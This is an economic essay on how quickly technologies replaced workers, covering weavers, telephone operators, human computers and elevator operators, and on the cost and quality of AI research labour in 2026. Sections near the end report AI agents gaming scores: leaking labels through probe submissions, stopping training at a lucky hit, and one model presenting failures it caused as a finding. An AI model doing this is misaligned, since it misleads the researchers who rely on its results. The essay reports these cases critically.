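A sceptic could accept all these facts and still deny that reorganisation caused much of the delay. On this view, firms waited because the new technology was too expensive or not good enough, and reorganised fairly promptly once it was worth having.

AT&T's early decades fit this view quite well. The machines matched operators only around 1917, and the company installed its first dial telephones two years later, so any organizational delay between having a good enough machine and first using it was probably short. AT&T worked on its numbering system and other changes while it improved the equipment, so we cannot tell from the archives how long either would have taken by itself.

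Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow adoption over the next 60 years mainly to costs. AT&T had a standard procedure for converting an exchange, yet small towns still waited for decades. Reorganisation could still have played some part in the effect of city size, because planning a conversion and replacing a building are partly fixed costs, which a large exchange can spread over more subscribers.

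Cost and quality also explain much of the delay in factories. In 1891, electricity was usually cheaper than steam for firms that needed a little power, but not for those that needed a lot. Alternating-current motors were simple and cheap, but their speed was hard to vary. Many machine tools had no place to attach a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Unit drive could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load.

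Even David's account depends heavily on cost. David and Wright explain that electrification sped up only when the real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially, after about 1914 to 1917. They attribute the earlier delay largely to old factories that were still too useful to replace, another example of Salter's rule. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old line shafts.

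Engineers had also long understood the idea. By 1904, most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and manufacturers had been designing new factories around group drive since the 1890s. So it seems unlikely that manufacturers waited until the 1920s mainly because nobody knew how to organise their factories. A count of new and old factories, like the one Hornbeck and colleagues made for mills, would test this much better, but Devine had no such data.

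To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would need users who gain equally from a technology but differ in how hard it is for them to adapt. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb come closer in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, which reinterprets an earlier study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Rural businesses had more to gain from communicating with the outside world over the internet, while city businesses could more easily find people who could set up complicated systems.

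Rural workplaces were more likely to use email and the web, which were easy to adopt and connected them to other places. City workplaces were more likely to use advanced internal software, which took expertise to install. Online sales systems connected businesses to other places but also took expertise to install, and Agrawal and colleagues report no consistent difference between city and country in their use. So the difficulty of adapting probably slows adoption, but a large enough benefit can offset it. The comparison isn't perfect, because city businesses may also have had more use for advanced software.

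AI laboratories could provide a cleaner comparison if two of them used equally good models at similar prices, but only one had already automated its tests and written down how its staff judge results. If that laboratory handed much more of its research to AI than the other did, cost or model quality could not easily explain the difference.

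## The workers: wage cuts, retraining and how long people stayed beside the machine

Workers, unlike horses and dams, can respond to the technology replacing them. They may accept lower pay, leave for other jobs or learn to run the new machine. Their employer may even need more of them if cheaper production attracts enough new customers. All of these outcomes affect the workers' lives, but only some affect how fast the substitution happens.

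### The handloom weavers

In the early nineteenth century, British handloom cotton weavers competed with the power loom by working for less and less. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how several hundred thousand skilled artisans were displaced by a smaller number of factory workers, who earned less than the artisans once had and worked in dangerous conditions. The weavers had few other options, and their real wages collapsed.

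Commonly quoted estimates put a handloom weaver's earnings at about 23 shillings a week in 1805, 8 shillings in 1820 and 6 shillings in the early 1830s. Prices fell too, but by much less. Similar estimates show how long the weavers held on:

| Year | Cotton handloom weavers in Britain | Power looms |
|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 100,000 |
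| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 |

Between 1820 and 1833, the number of power looms rose sevenfold, but the number of handloom weavers fell by only about a tenth. If we count each weaver as one loom, the pace from 1820 to 1850 implies a takeover time of about 29 years. The power loom's share of cloth output rose sooner than its share of looms, because it wove faster than a person could.

A pay cut delays crossover by making the incumbent cheaper. The calculation is like the one for Salter's rule, with g again the rate at which the new technology's cost falls:

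delay = ln(incumbent's cost before the cut ÷ its cost after the cut) ÷ g

Suppose wages were the whole cost of weaving by hand. If the power loom's cost fell at a continuously compounded rate of 5% a year, a wage cut from 23 shillings to 6 would keep hand weaving cheaper for an extra 27 years. At a rate of 100% a year, it would do so for only 16 months. If wages were half the cost, the delays would be about nine years and less than six months. So when a competing technology is getting cheaper as fast as AI is, even a ruinous pay cut keeps workers competitive on cost for very little extra time.

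Pay cuts probably explain only part of the weavers' survival. Most of the fall in earnings came before 1820, when power looms were still rare. Weaving was easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up. Early power looms also worked best on plain, coarse cloth, so handloom weavers kept the finer and fancier work for longer, much as corn farmers kept their horses.

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that weavers' high pay around 1800 gave inventors more reason to develop a machine to replace them. If he is right, lower pay can slow a substitution both by keeping workers competitive with the machine and by reducing the incentive to improve it.

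### The telephone operators

Telephone operators had much less chance to compete by accepting lower pay, because most of the local jobs in an exchange disappeared on the night it switched to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross studied what happened to these women, and to younger women who would have taken the same jobs, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

The researchers studied 2,846 American cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted at least one telephone exchange to dial service by 1940. Larger cities generally converted first, but the exact date could be almost arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. The researchers could therefore compare operators in cities that had converted with those in cities that had not yet converted.

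Following the women from one census to the next was harder, because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood. The table shows how much a conversion changed an operator's chances ten years later, in percentage points:

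| Outcome ten years later | Operators aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| In another job in the telephone industry | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Working at all | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |

The drop in employment is statistically clear only for the oldest group. These women lost the most because they were the most likely to have made a career of the job. Most of the younger women would have left within ten years anyway.

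Women who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected. A 1933 government report covers 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and another 33 had found work in other industries, which left 27 with neither kind of job.

Young women who reached working age after the conversion did better. The share of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed, and more of them became secretaries or waitresses. This is fairly good evidence against a large rise in unemployment. But the margin of error on the change in employment is bigger than the loss of operator jobs, so the result does not prove that every lost job had a replacement.

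The national totals show how AT&T could automate quickly without dismissing everyone. The telephone industry had 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and still 153,000 in 1940, when most Bell telephones had dial service. But the number of operators who were young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T had mostly recruited from, fell by about 60% during the 1930s. The number of all other operators, many of them older women, rose by nearly half.

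The pattern resembles the collapse in horse breeding, although automation was only part of the cause. The Depression also gave women with jobs a reason to keep them.

### The human computers

Human computers are the closest precedent for AI researchers because they did research work. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958, employed hundreds of them, nearly all women. They read measurements from film, calculated the results with slide rules and mechanical calculators, and plotted them for the engineers.

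*When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes the largest group of human computers, at the Langley laboratory in Virginia. The group began with five women in 1935 and had trained about 400 by 1946. Engineers had previously done their own calculations. According to a 1942 report, a human computer could do more in a morning than an engineer working alone could in a day.

NACA acquired an electronic computer for Langley in 1947, but people went on doing calculations there into the 1970s. As late as 1967, Langley hired Christine Darden as a human computer. She had studied programming in college, and five years after she was hired she moved into research on sonic booms and eventually became an engineer. Slow adoption explains only part of the two decades between the first machine and her hiring, because the early machine could not do every job that the human computers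 did.

The records are more detailed for NASA's flight research center in the California desert, now part of Edwards Air Force Base. Sheryll Powers, an engineer who joined in 1963, wrote a short paper about the women there and then a longer history, which NASA published. Aircraft instruments recorded pressure and other measurements as lines on film, and the computers had to measure these lines by hand before they could calculate anything.

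Digital computers began to take over the calculations in the early to mid-1960s, but people still had to read the film. That work disappeared after the center began recording measurements on magnetic tape in the late 1960s. As with the Farmall tractor in corn country, the people became unnecessary only when new equipment took over the work the first machines had left them.

Most of the human computers who stayed went on to run programs that other people had written, according to Powers, in *A Biased Historical Perspective of Women in the Engineering Field at Dryden*. Four moved to better jobs. Mary Little became head of the programming and data processing branch, and Roxanah Yancey, Katharine Armistead and Betty Scott Love moved into engineering. The others eventually quit, retired or took different jobs.

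Powers identified 29 women who had worked as computers at the center between 1946 and 1954. Four is 14% of 29, but the true success rate among women whose work the machines took over could be well above or below that. Many of the 29 had probably left long before the digital computers arrived, since most women there quit soon after marrying. The list also leaves out women who started after 1954.

The other available figure comes from ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army funded during the Second World War to calculate the paths of shells. Nearly 200 women worked on the project as human computers, and six of them became its first programmers, according to *When Computers Were Women*. That is about 3%, but it counts only the first programming jobs on one machine, and some of the other women may have become programmers elsewhere.

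There is no reliable estimate of how many human computers became programmers, but several things clearly affected their chances. Programming at the California center initially required a college degree, which most of its locally hired computers did not have. The center also recruited at least three women from outside as programmers. Little and Yancey had mathematics degrees, but Love had no degree.

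Contact with engineers also seems to have affected the women's chances of promotion. Until the early 1950s, the human computers sat near the engineers, did much the same work as junior engineers and often appeared as co-authors on reports. Then the center grew and moved them into a separate computing group. It could also hire men who had earned engineering degrees after the war. By the time digital computers arrived, many of the women had already lost the kind of work that might have led to promotion.

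At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, prejudice had the opposite effect. Holland, writing for the History Channel, explains that most of the male engineers there distrusted the new machines and regarded programming as women's work, so they left it to the human computers, who became the laboratory's first programmers. People who work beside a new machine may therefore get the best jobs partly because others have not yet realised those jobs are valuable.

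Distrust of the machines also kept some people calculating. Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) mentions that before his 1962 flight into orbit, the astronaut John Glenn asked Katherine Johnson to check the electronic computer's results by hand. But checking a few important results takes far fewer people than calculating all of them, so most of the jobs can disappear even when human checks are still needed.

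### When employment rises first

Employment can also grow even as a machine saves a great deal of labor. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that the number of production workers in American cotton textiles, steel and cars rose for decades as each worker produced more, and then fell.

The calculation behind this is simple. The number of workers an industry needs is the amount that customers buy divided by the output of each worker. In a competitive market, higher output per worker leads to lower prices. What happens next depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%:

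change in employment ≈ (price elasticity of demand − 1) × change in output per worker

If the elasticity is above 1, sales grow faster than output per worker, and the industry needs more people. Bessen's rough estimates show the elasticity falling a long way:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
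| Cars | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

In 1810, a 1% rise in output per cotton worker would have raised employment by about 1.1%, but in 1995 it would have reduced employment by about 1%. Bessen explains that people buy an expensive product only for its most valuable uses. When cloth is expensive, they may own a single set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes, and then curtains. Eventually they have nearly all the cloth they want, and they buy little more when the price falls again.

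During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but people bought 100 times as much cotton cloth, so the total hours of work more than tripled. Employment later fell. One large part of the textile industry went from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition caused some of that loss.

Bessen's model closely matches employment in the three industries over long periods. It is less useful for predicting when employment in another industry will start to fall, because nobody can observe in advance how much of a product people will eventually want. It also assumes that every unit of output still needs some human work, so it does not apply to a general substitute, as the tractor eventually became for the horse. The boom in cotton did not save the handloom weavers, because factories increasingly made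 the extra cloth.

So a laboratory could hire more researchers even while AI did a growing share of the research, if the extra work still needed people. Rising employment would show that people were still useful for some of the research, but it would not rule out AI taking over the rest.

### How long people could help a chess engine

Chess shows how long people can remain useful to a machine that already outperforms them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In the following years, *freestyle* tournaments let people play with help from chess programs, called engines. At first the people clearly added something. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a major freestyle tournament against grandmasters who also had engines.

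Later evidence conflicts on whether people improved the engines' play. In a 2014 tournament, teams of people and engines reportedly won 53 games and engines alone won 42. These totals are weak evidence that people helped, because they do not account for differences in hardware or in the number of games each side played. In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine reportedly finished first and the best team with a human member finished third.

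Researchers can also judge the moves instead of the results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses the engine Stockfish 4 to analyze games from freestyle, computer-only and correspondence chess. The comparison is difficult because some computer tournaments were fairly fast, while correspondence players can spend days on a move. An engine may also underrate a move and wrongly count it as a mistake.

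Some correspondence chess players believe they still find plans that an engine would miss. Sceptics think these players mostly contribute patience and computing time, and that putting the same effort into better hardware would work at least as well. Most top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results who is right.

Human help probably stopped making much difference in ordinary timed chess games in the mid-2010s, nearly two decades after Deep Blue. By then, the best engines were hundreds of rating points ahead of any human player. Cotra's remark that a human partner only makes the play worse describes the end of a long period in which people helped. If people stop being useful when the machine's lead reaches a certain size, rather than after a certain number of years, faster progress would shorten the period in which they can help.

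In chess, people can also easily tell when a human partner adds nothing to an engine, because every game has a clear result and anyone can compare the pair with the engine playing alone. In research, it can take months to find out whether a person's correction improved a project. A laboratory might therefore keep people after they have stopped helping, or remove them while they are still helping.

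### The elevator operators

Elevator operators kept their jobs long after a machine could do them. Manufacturers were selling push-button elevators by the 1890s, but many large buildings still employed operators in the 1950s. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those that remained in 2010, and found that elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared largely because of automation.

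The first push-button elevators were not good enough for a busy office tower. They typically answered one call at a time, which was fine in a small apartment building. In a tower, operators had to stop the car level with the floor, work the doors and coordinate with other elevators. Systems that could manage a group of elevators without operators became available only around 1950. A common explanation for why operators stayed, that passengers were afraid to ride without one, leaves out these technical limits.

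If we count from that date, operators lasted about two more decades in most large buildings, rather than 70 or 80 years. Owners also had to pay to convert their old elevators, so Salter's rule would predict some delay even if every passenger had trusted the machine. Passengers' fear may have persuaded some owners to keep operators in elevators that could already run themselves, but we don't need it to explain the decades before 1950.

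Strikes could have either sped up or slowed the replacement of elevator operators. When New York's elevator operators and other building workers walked out in September 1945, many office workers could not get to their desks, which gave building owners a strong reason to want elevators that needed no operators. But a strong union could also negotiate a contract that protected its members' jobs.

The telephone industry is a rough comparison. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where operators had formed a union by 1920 were about nine percentage points more likely to have converted an exchange to dial by 1940, after allowing for population and other differences. So unions do not seem to have delayed dial service, but they may not have hastened it either, because company-run unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s.

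Regulation has a more predictable effect. If a city requires an attendant in every elevator, building owners save little by installing automatic ones. A study comparing cities with and without such rules could show how much they mattered. Without such a study, the late arrival of good group controls is the best-supported explanation for most of the delay. Trust, strikes and regulation are plausible reasons for some of the delay after those controls arrived.

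### Retraining and speed

Retraining greatly helped some workers, such as the human computers who became programmers or engineers. There is much less evidence that a lack of retraining slowed the adoption of machines. AT&T asked local businesses to help find jobs for displaced operators, but it could convert an exchange without retraining them first. Few operators moved to other jobs in the telephone industry, and many would soon have left anyway.

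Retraining matters more to the speed of a substitution when the new machine needs skilled people to run it. In a separate study of American weavers, Bessen found that a weaver running seven or eight power looms in 1902 produced more than 25 times as much cloth per hour as a weaver making comparable cloth on one handloom in 1802. He attributes much of the saving in labor to what weavers learned rather than to new inventions.

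Retraining can speed up the replacement of labor. If every weaver had managed only one or two power looms, the factories would have needed many more weavers and saved much less on wages. Researchers who learn to direct several AI systems at once could speed up replacement in the same way, because their skill makes each additional system more useful to the laboratory.

Employers can also get those skills by hiring, as the California center did when it recruited programmers. Retraining existing workers then mainly affects who gets the new jobs, and changes the speed of replacement only if suitable newcomers are scarce. If the machine eventually runs without people, even a shortage of skilled workers no longer slows replacement.

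## What AI research labor costs, and whether it is good enough

Text from an AI model costs far less than text from a human researcher. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models in November 2026, costs $40 per million output *tokens* (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and a million of them make roughly 750,000 words. METR (2026) values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, to match a salary of about $300,000 a year. At that rate, a researcher who wrote 1,000 words an hour would cost nearly 3,000 times as much per word as the model.

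But AI was already far cheaper per word when it could do hardly any research. Anthropic reports that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A price per hour has the same flaw, since an *agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps, may work for an hour and produce nothing worth keeping. The price needs to be adjusted for quality, as with tractors.

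### The cost per accepted result

A better measure is what a laboratory pays for each result it can use:

cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

AI has reached crossover for a task when its cost per usable result is lower than the cost of having a person do it. We calculate the AI's cost by adding the cost of one attempt to the cost of checking it, then dividing by the success rate, because the laboratory also pays for failures. If half of all attempts succeed, it pays on average for two attempts and two checks per usable result.

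Suppose an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 76% of the time, and a researcher could do the same task in four hours, for $600. The answer then depends almost entirely on the cost of checking:

| Cost of checking each attempt | Cost per accepted result | Success rate AI needs to beat $600 |
|---|---|---|
| $150 (one hour) | $263 | 33% |
| $500 (over three hours) | $724 | 92% |

Using AI is cheaper than using a human researcher if checking the AI's work costs less than $406. If checking takes as long as doing the task, AI cannot save money at any price unless the laboratory is willing to skip the check.

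The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false because a model may fail at the same task repeatedly. The laboratory could instead let the model try once and give any failure to a researcher. The average cost would then be $344 with the cheap check and $694 with the expensive one, and the break-even point would be the same.

A more worrying assumption is that checking catches every failure. If the $150 check misses one failure in ten, about 3% of the accepted results will be wrong. AI's cost advantage disappears if each wrong result causes more than about $11,000 of damage, which is plausible when a wrong result can lead to a wasted training run. People also make mistakes, so only the additional errors from using AI should count against it. Human checks miss things too. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught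 about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the checks in place at the time had missed.

For ordinary programming, an AI model's attempt at a task is now so cheap that checking the result is nearly the whole cost. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs for a total of $75, or about $1.29 per success. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, cost about twice as much per success. If a programmer who is paid $150 an hour spent ten minutes checking each run, each accepted result would cost about $28, and checking would account for 95% of that.

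### Falling prices and longer tasks

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that this is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a slower decline, of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

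Even a 13-fold fall in the model's price does little to lower the cost of an accepted result when checking is the main expense. In the four-hour example, it would cut the cost of an attempt from $50 to about $4. With the $150 check, the cost per accepted result would fall from $263 to $202. With the $500 check, it would fall to $663, and the researcher would be cheaper even if the model were free. Raising the success rate from 76% to 95% would do more, bringing the cost with the $500 check down to $579 even if each attempt still cost $50.

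Laboratories also want the newest models to do the longest tasks, which might be getting more expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the cost of running an agent by the time a person would need for the same task. By this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's earlier o3 model cost $350 an hour on tasks long enough that it failed half of them. On Ord's figures, each GPT-5 attempt at a two-hour task would cost $240, while a researcher paid $150 an hour could do the task for $300. With half the attempts failing, each success would cost $480, not including the cost of checking the work.

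METR's records of individual runs suggest that these estimates are much too high. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Ord's method budgets more than $10 for such tasks because the budget must also cover the much longer tasks that the model sometimes completes. Across successive models, successful runs near the limit of each model's ability have cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost for the same task, with no upward trend. If an attempt costs 3% of the human price and half of attempts succeed, AI is cheaper as long as checking each attempt costs less than 47% of the human price.

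The 3% figure is probably somewhat too low, since models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks. It also includes only the cost of tokens, which is reasonable for most programming, but a research agent also needs chips to run experiments, and these can easily cost more than the tokens.

Total spending is rising despite the falling prices. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Even at the July to September rate, a year's spending would pay more than 130,000 junior researchers. But the total includes the cost of training models and serving customers, so it is a poor measure of what Anthropic pays for AI research labor.

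A laboratory could sensibly spend a great deal on AI for tasks it would never hand over completely, so a large token bill wouldn't show that AI had become a cheaper substitute for researchers. If a laboratory spends $30,000 a year on tokens for someone it pays $300,000, it breaks even once that person gets 10% more done.

### An $18,000 research project

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that allows an unusually direct comparison of cost and quality. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

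The score measured how far a method moved the strong model from its weak teacher's performance (0%) toward the performance it would have reached by training on correct answers (100%). Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 23%. Nine agents working in parallel for five days reached 97%. They used about 800 agent-hours and, according to Anthropic's announcement, about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

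METR's figure of $150 an hour for a researcher is almost seven times the agents' hourly cost, but the agents worked about seven times as many hours. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would cost about $16,800, not counting the chips for their experiments. The agents therefore cost roughly the same in total, but produced a much better result.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, who were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times. Researchers given more time to look for a new method might well have recovered more than 23%.

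The $18,000 also excludes human labor. People chose the problem, assembled the datasets, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different research direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and scored lower. Every 100 hours of this preparation would have added $15,000 at METR's rate, though a laboratory could spread the cost over many later projects that used the same setup.

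The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single answer and learned the correct label from whether the score went up. On a set of coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of addressing the research question. Wen and colleagues patched some of these loopholes, but the agents found others. An automatic score makes results quick to check, but somebody still has to confirm that a high score reflects progress on the research question and not a loophole.

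The results transferred unevenly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, reports that the agents' best method scored 94% on new mathematics problems and 47% on coding, still twice the human baseline. A second method worked for mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

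The researchers suspect that they implemented the method badly, and one failed transfer is weak evidence about how often such methods would work. But the failure shows that whether AI had reached crossover depends on what result the laboratory would accept. AI had clearly reached it if the laboratory wanted a high score on the original problem, but a laboratory that wanted a better production model had spent $18,000 and had nothing to use yet.

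### When people become the better buy

METR's experiment suggests that AI can be cheaper than human researchers for the first improvements to a piece of software and more expensive for later ones. The experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

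METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. It based this on two prolific contributors' reports of how long their entries had taken, and on an AI model's estimates of the hours behind the other entries. It then gave several AI agents up to $10,000 each for tokens and chips, and looked for each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement as the agent. An agent is the better buy only for budgets below its horizon.

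Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had found an improvement of about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human labor would have produced about 4%. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks that its setup used chips wastefully, but that a more efficient one would not greatly change the horizons.

Checking mattered here too, because the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR reran their solutions. The newer models' gains were real, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted the ideas behind only 50 to 60% of the speedup. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training the first time the model happened to reach the target.

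These horizons are very uncertain because nobody recorded how long people had worked. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labor instead of $2,500, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The models are also several months old. The agents quickly ran out of good ideas, mostly adjusting settings when people might have redesigned part of the system, and this finding seems more robust than the horizons.

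Anthropic gets a far better result on a similar task with an easier starting point. It asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours, worth $600 to $1,200, to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Code that people have already spent two years optimizing leaves very little, and much of the work at a leading laboratory is probably closer to that kind of code.

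### How often Claude succeeds

The 76% in the four-hour example is Claude's actual success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic in May 2026. Six months earlier it was about 26%. If each attempt costs $50 and each check costs $150, a task that a researcher would do for $600 would have cost about $769 with AI in late 2025 and $263 by May. AI would have gone from costing more than a researcher to costing less than half as much, without any fall in the price of the model.

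The 76% may be too high. Anthropic counts a session as successful if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked, without needing corrections. That copy can miss errors that appear only later. Employees also choose which tasks to give Claude, so the mix can change from month to month. Still, a rise of 50 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting Claude less often throughout the past year.

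Anthropic also tested a different skill, knowing what to try next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude to propose a next step after showing it only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

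Those moments favored the model, because Anthropic picked them knowing that the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in everyday research, researchers would have to take wrong turns at more than two-thirds of such moments for the model to beat them more than half the time. With so few examples, the 64% also has a margin of error of about eight points.

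AI suggestions can be useful even when most are worse than the researcher's own ideas, because reading one takes a minute and the researcher can ignore it. Replacing the researcher's judgment is much harder, because somebody has to decide whether a suggestion is good, and that may take as much thought as coming up with a next step.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work it pays its staff to do, which includes planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff graded each result against the standard they would expect of a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

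Although the work scored 65%, Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected it or sent it back on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so the success rate in the formula was close to zero. Such work can still save money as a draft if the attempt, the check and the repairs together cost less than starting from scratch, but a person remains in charge of the task.

Some of the mistakes were hard to spot from the finished work alone. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To catch this kind of error, a checker has to go back through the experiment, which is much closer to the $500 check than the $150 one.

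Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. With that task removed, it is a little less surprising that no model passed any of the others. Epoch's staff study AI rather than build it, so the test is better evidence about planning and interpreting research than about engineering.

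*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark that includes tasks in which AI improves AI. The best model scored 12% across all subjects, but the benchmark was designed to be difficult for the best models, so the score is weak evidence of how well AI can do the more routine work that fills most of a researcher's week.

### Where the crossover has come

By late 2026, AI had reached crossover mainly for tasks whose results a laboratory can check cheaply. The judgments below are rough because nobody has published the cost of each attempt, the cost of checking it and the success rate for the same set of research tasks.

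| Task | Has AI reached crossover? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine code and basic charts | Yes | Over 90% success at about a dollar per attempt on web programming; Epoch AI has partly handed over basic charts |
| Debugging and other open-ended engineering | Probably, by spring 2026, if a fix is easy to confirm | Success at Anthropic rose from about 26% to 76% in six months |
| Improving a fixed score | Yes for the first gains, no for large gains on highly optimized code | METR's agents fell behind people after a few thousand dollars |
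| Inventing a training method | Yes on one problem with an automatic score, not yet shown for production models | 97% against 23% in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but no clear gain on Sonnet 4 |
| Planning experiments and interpreting results | No | No model met Epoch AI's employee standard in November |
| Choosing the next step or the problem | No, though AI is useful for suggestions | Models beat strong human moves about 20% of the time |

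An entry-level researcher does several of these tasks, so the job could remain even if AI took over those in the first two rows. METR mentions a survey about Mythos Preview in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. The other 14 did not, even though Claude could by then finish many of the tasks that once took up most of such a researcher's day.

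## How much research work AI has taken over inside the laboratories

A laboratory may keep giving a task to people after AI has reached crossover for it, so we also need to know how much work has moved to AI. Anthropic has published two measures of this, the share of its code that Claude writes and the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads.

### The code

In February 2025, Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, its coding agent. Until then, Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company added to its shared codebase. By May 2026, it was writing more than 80%, according to Anthropic.

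Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its system for attributing code misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure excludes. Researchers write a lot of experimental code, so the higher figure may be more accurate for research.

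The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

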